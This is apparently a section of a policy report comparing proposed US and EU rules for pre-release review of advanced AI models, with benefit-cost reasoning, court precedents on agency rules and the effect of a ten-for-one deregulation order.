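| American AI Security Act | Release waits for a review, then goes ahead if the government is late | Short delays to safe models, and misses when reviewers are late | House bill since November, in committee |
| Senate talks on a duty of care | Undecided | Depends on the standard of proof | No text published by mid-September |
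| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer releases the model | Misses | Leaked in October |

On 2 June, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. A developer that expects a bad result can stay away, so careful companies are the most likely to take part, and they would probably have found many of the same problems themselves.

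The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release or after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed the deadline.

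The deadline protects developers from indefinite agency delay by limiting the wait to two months. The risk is that reviews of the most complicated and worrying models are the most likely to run late. If the NSA finished eight reviews out of ten and the other two models accounted for half of the danger, the mandate would lose half of its benefit.

American drug law once had the same default. From 1938, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. An AI law that sets a review deadline should at least pause it while the developer owes the reviewers information.

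Senate negotiators are considering a bill that would instead give developers a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report recounted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

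Under a duty of care, courts can apply the benefit-cost test. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the damage. That is nearly the inequality from the beginning of this report, with λ set to 1. But negligence cases usually come after the harm, when a company that caused $100 billion of damage may be unable to pay. The power to block a release lets the government act before the harm, provided it doesn't need near-certain proof to use that power.

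Anthropic's position appears to have shifted. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to aircraft, which must pass testing before they fly. The company's policy proposal would have required outside testing and let the government block models with severe risks. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophic risk was imminent. A model that could help someone plan an attack next year might not meet that test. The test's strictness would depend on whether a judge accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe as a risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite a separate provision that would override some state laws.

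These bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

The state laws leave release decisions to developers. New York's 2025 text barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and would have let the attorney general enforce this in court, but the 2026 amendments removed the ban. Both states can still penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety plan.

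European law places the burden on the developer earlier, in deciding which models the strictest duties cover. The European Commission (2025) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it can designate other models too. According to European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue against the classification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that the developer bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. Under this presumption, wrongly classifying a model as risky does less harm than missing a risky one, because the developer can correct the mistake by supplying evidence. The July 2026 changes to the AI Act postponed many other duties but left these in place, according to National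 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A developer still doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### What the White House and the courts accept

An agency that writes its own testing rule must usually get it past OIRA, the White House review office, and then defend it in court. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, reported in 2022 that agencies had withdrawn about 6% of the rules under review and that OIRA had returned less than 1%. These figures don't count rules that agencies weakened during review or never proposed.

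OMB lets agencies rely on benefits they can't quantify, and courts have generally allowed this too. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice mostly means the agency failed to give reasons for its choices. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld reporting duties for certain investment funds, although the regulator had not quantified the benefit of preventing financial crises. The court wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." That reasoning would help an AI incident-reporting rule, whose main benefit is also information about rare disasters.

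Courts have been less forgiving when agencies treated an uncertain benefit as zero. In 2008 another appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards because the government had given no value to lower carbon emissions. The court said estimates varied widely, but the value was "certainly not zero." A future administration that repealed an AI testing rule without counting the disasters the rule might prevent could face the same objection.

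Agencies also have to consider costs. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate mercury from power plants, though it didn't require a formal analysis in dollars. An agency that ignored forgone benefits when regulating AI would risk a similar ruling.

The bigger legal problem for an AI testing rule is probably whether the agency has the authority to issue it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so judges now decide for themselves what a law allows. If no statute lets the agency require the tests, even a perfect benefit-cost analysis won't make the rule lawful.

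### Ten rules out, one rule in

The January 2025 order that requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one makes a costly testing rule harder to adopt, however large its benefits. Suppose a $100 billion disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a mandate that costs $526 million a year cuts that chance by a fifth. The mandate would prevent $1 billion in expected damage a year, for a net gain of $474 million. The order doesn't count the $1 billion, so the agency must still find repeals that save $526 million.

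Those repeals have costs too. If the old rules prevented $700 million of harm a year, society would lose $174 million by repealing them, and the net gain from the exchange would fall to $300 million. If they prevented no harm, the exchange would be better than the mandate alone. The order works well only when agencies have plenty of bad rules to repeal, and a new AI safety office would have few rules of any kind.

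The order also favours cheaper rules over those with higher net benefits. In the first section's invented figures, adding tests for the most capable models to a reporting rule raised its cost from $20 million to $100 million and its net benefits from $40 million to $70 million. An agency that could find only $20 million in savings would have to choose reporting alone and give up $30 million a year in net benefits.

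An agency can avoid the order by relying on voluntary agreements, or it can try to use the national security exemption. The NSA would have a strong case for exempting its reviews. Congress can also write the duties into a statute, which the order can't override.

### Does the analysis change the decision?

Economists who have studied federal rules mostly doubt that economic analysis has much influence on them. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that it had not had much impact. Jerry Ellig and colleagues wrote in 2012 that it rarely if ever determines an agency's decision, though it occasionally affects important parts of the decision and more often has smaller effects. This matches Shapiro's experience at OIRA, where presidents' preferences almost always prevailed over the analysis. Officials often write the analysis after they have chosen the rule, and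 then use it mainly to defend their choice.

The AI-related rules fit the pattern. California's privacy regulator raised its estimate of benefits by $96 billion while making its audits less demanding, and CISA rejected cheaper versions of its reporting rule without estimating the benefits that would be lost. Analysis is more likely to influence details such as coverage and deadlines, where officials have less at stake politically.

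California could use analysis in this way for its coverage thresholds. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested groups, and how easily developers and outsiders can tell which companies the law covers. The listed factors don't include how much harm the covered models could do or what compliance costs.
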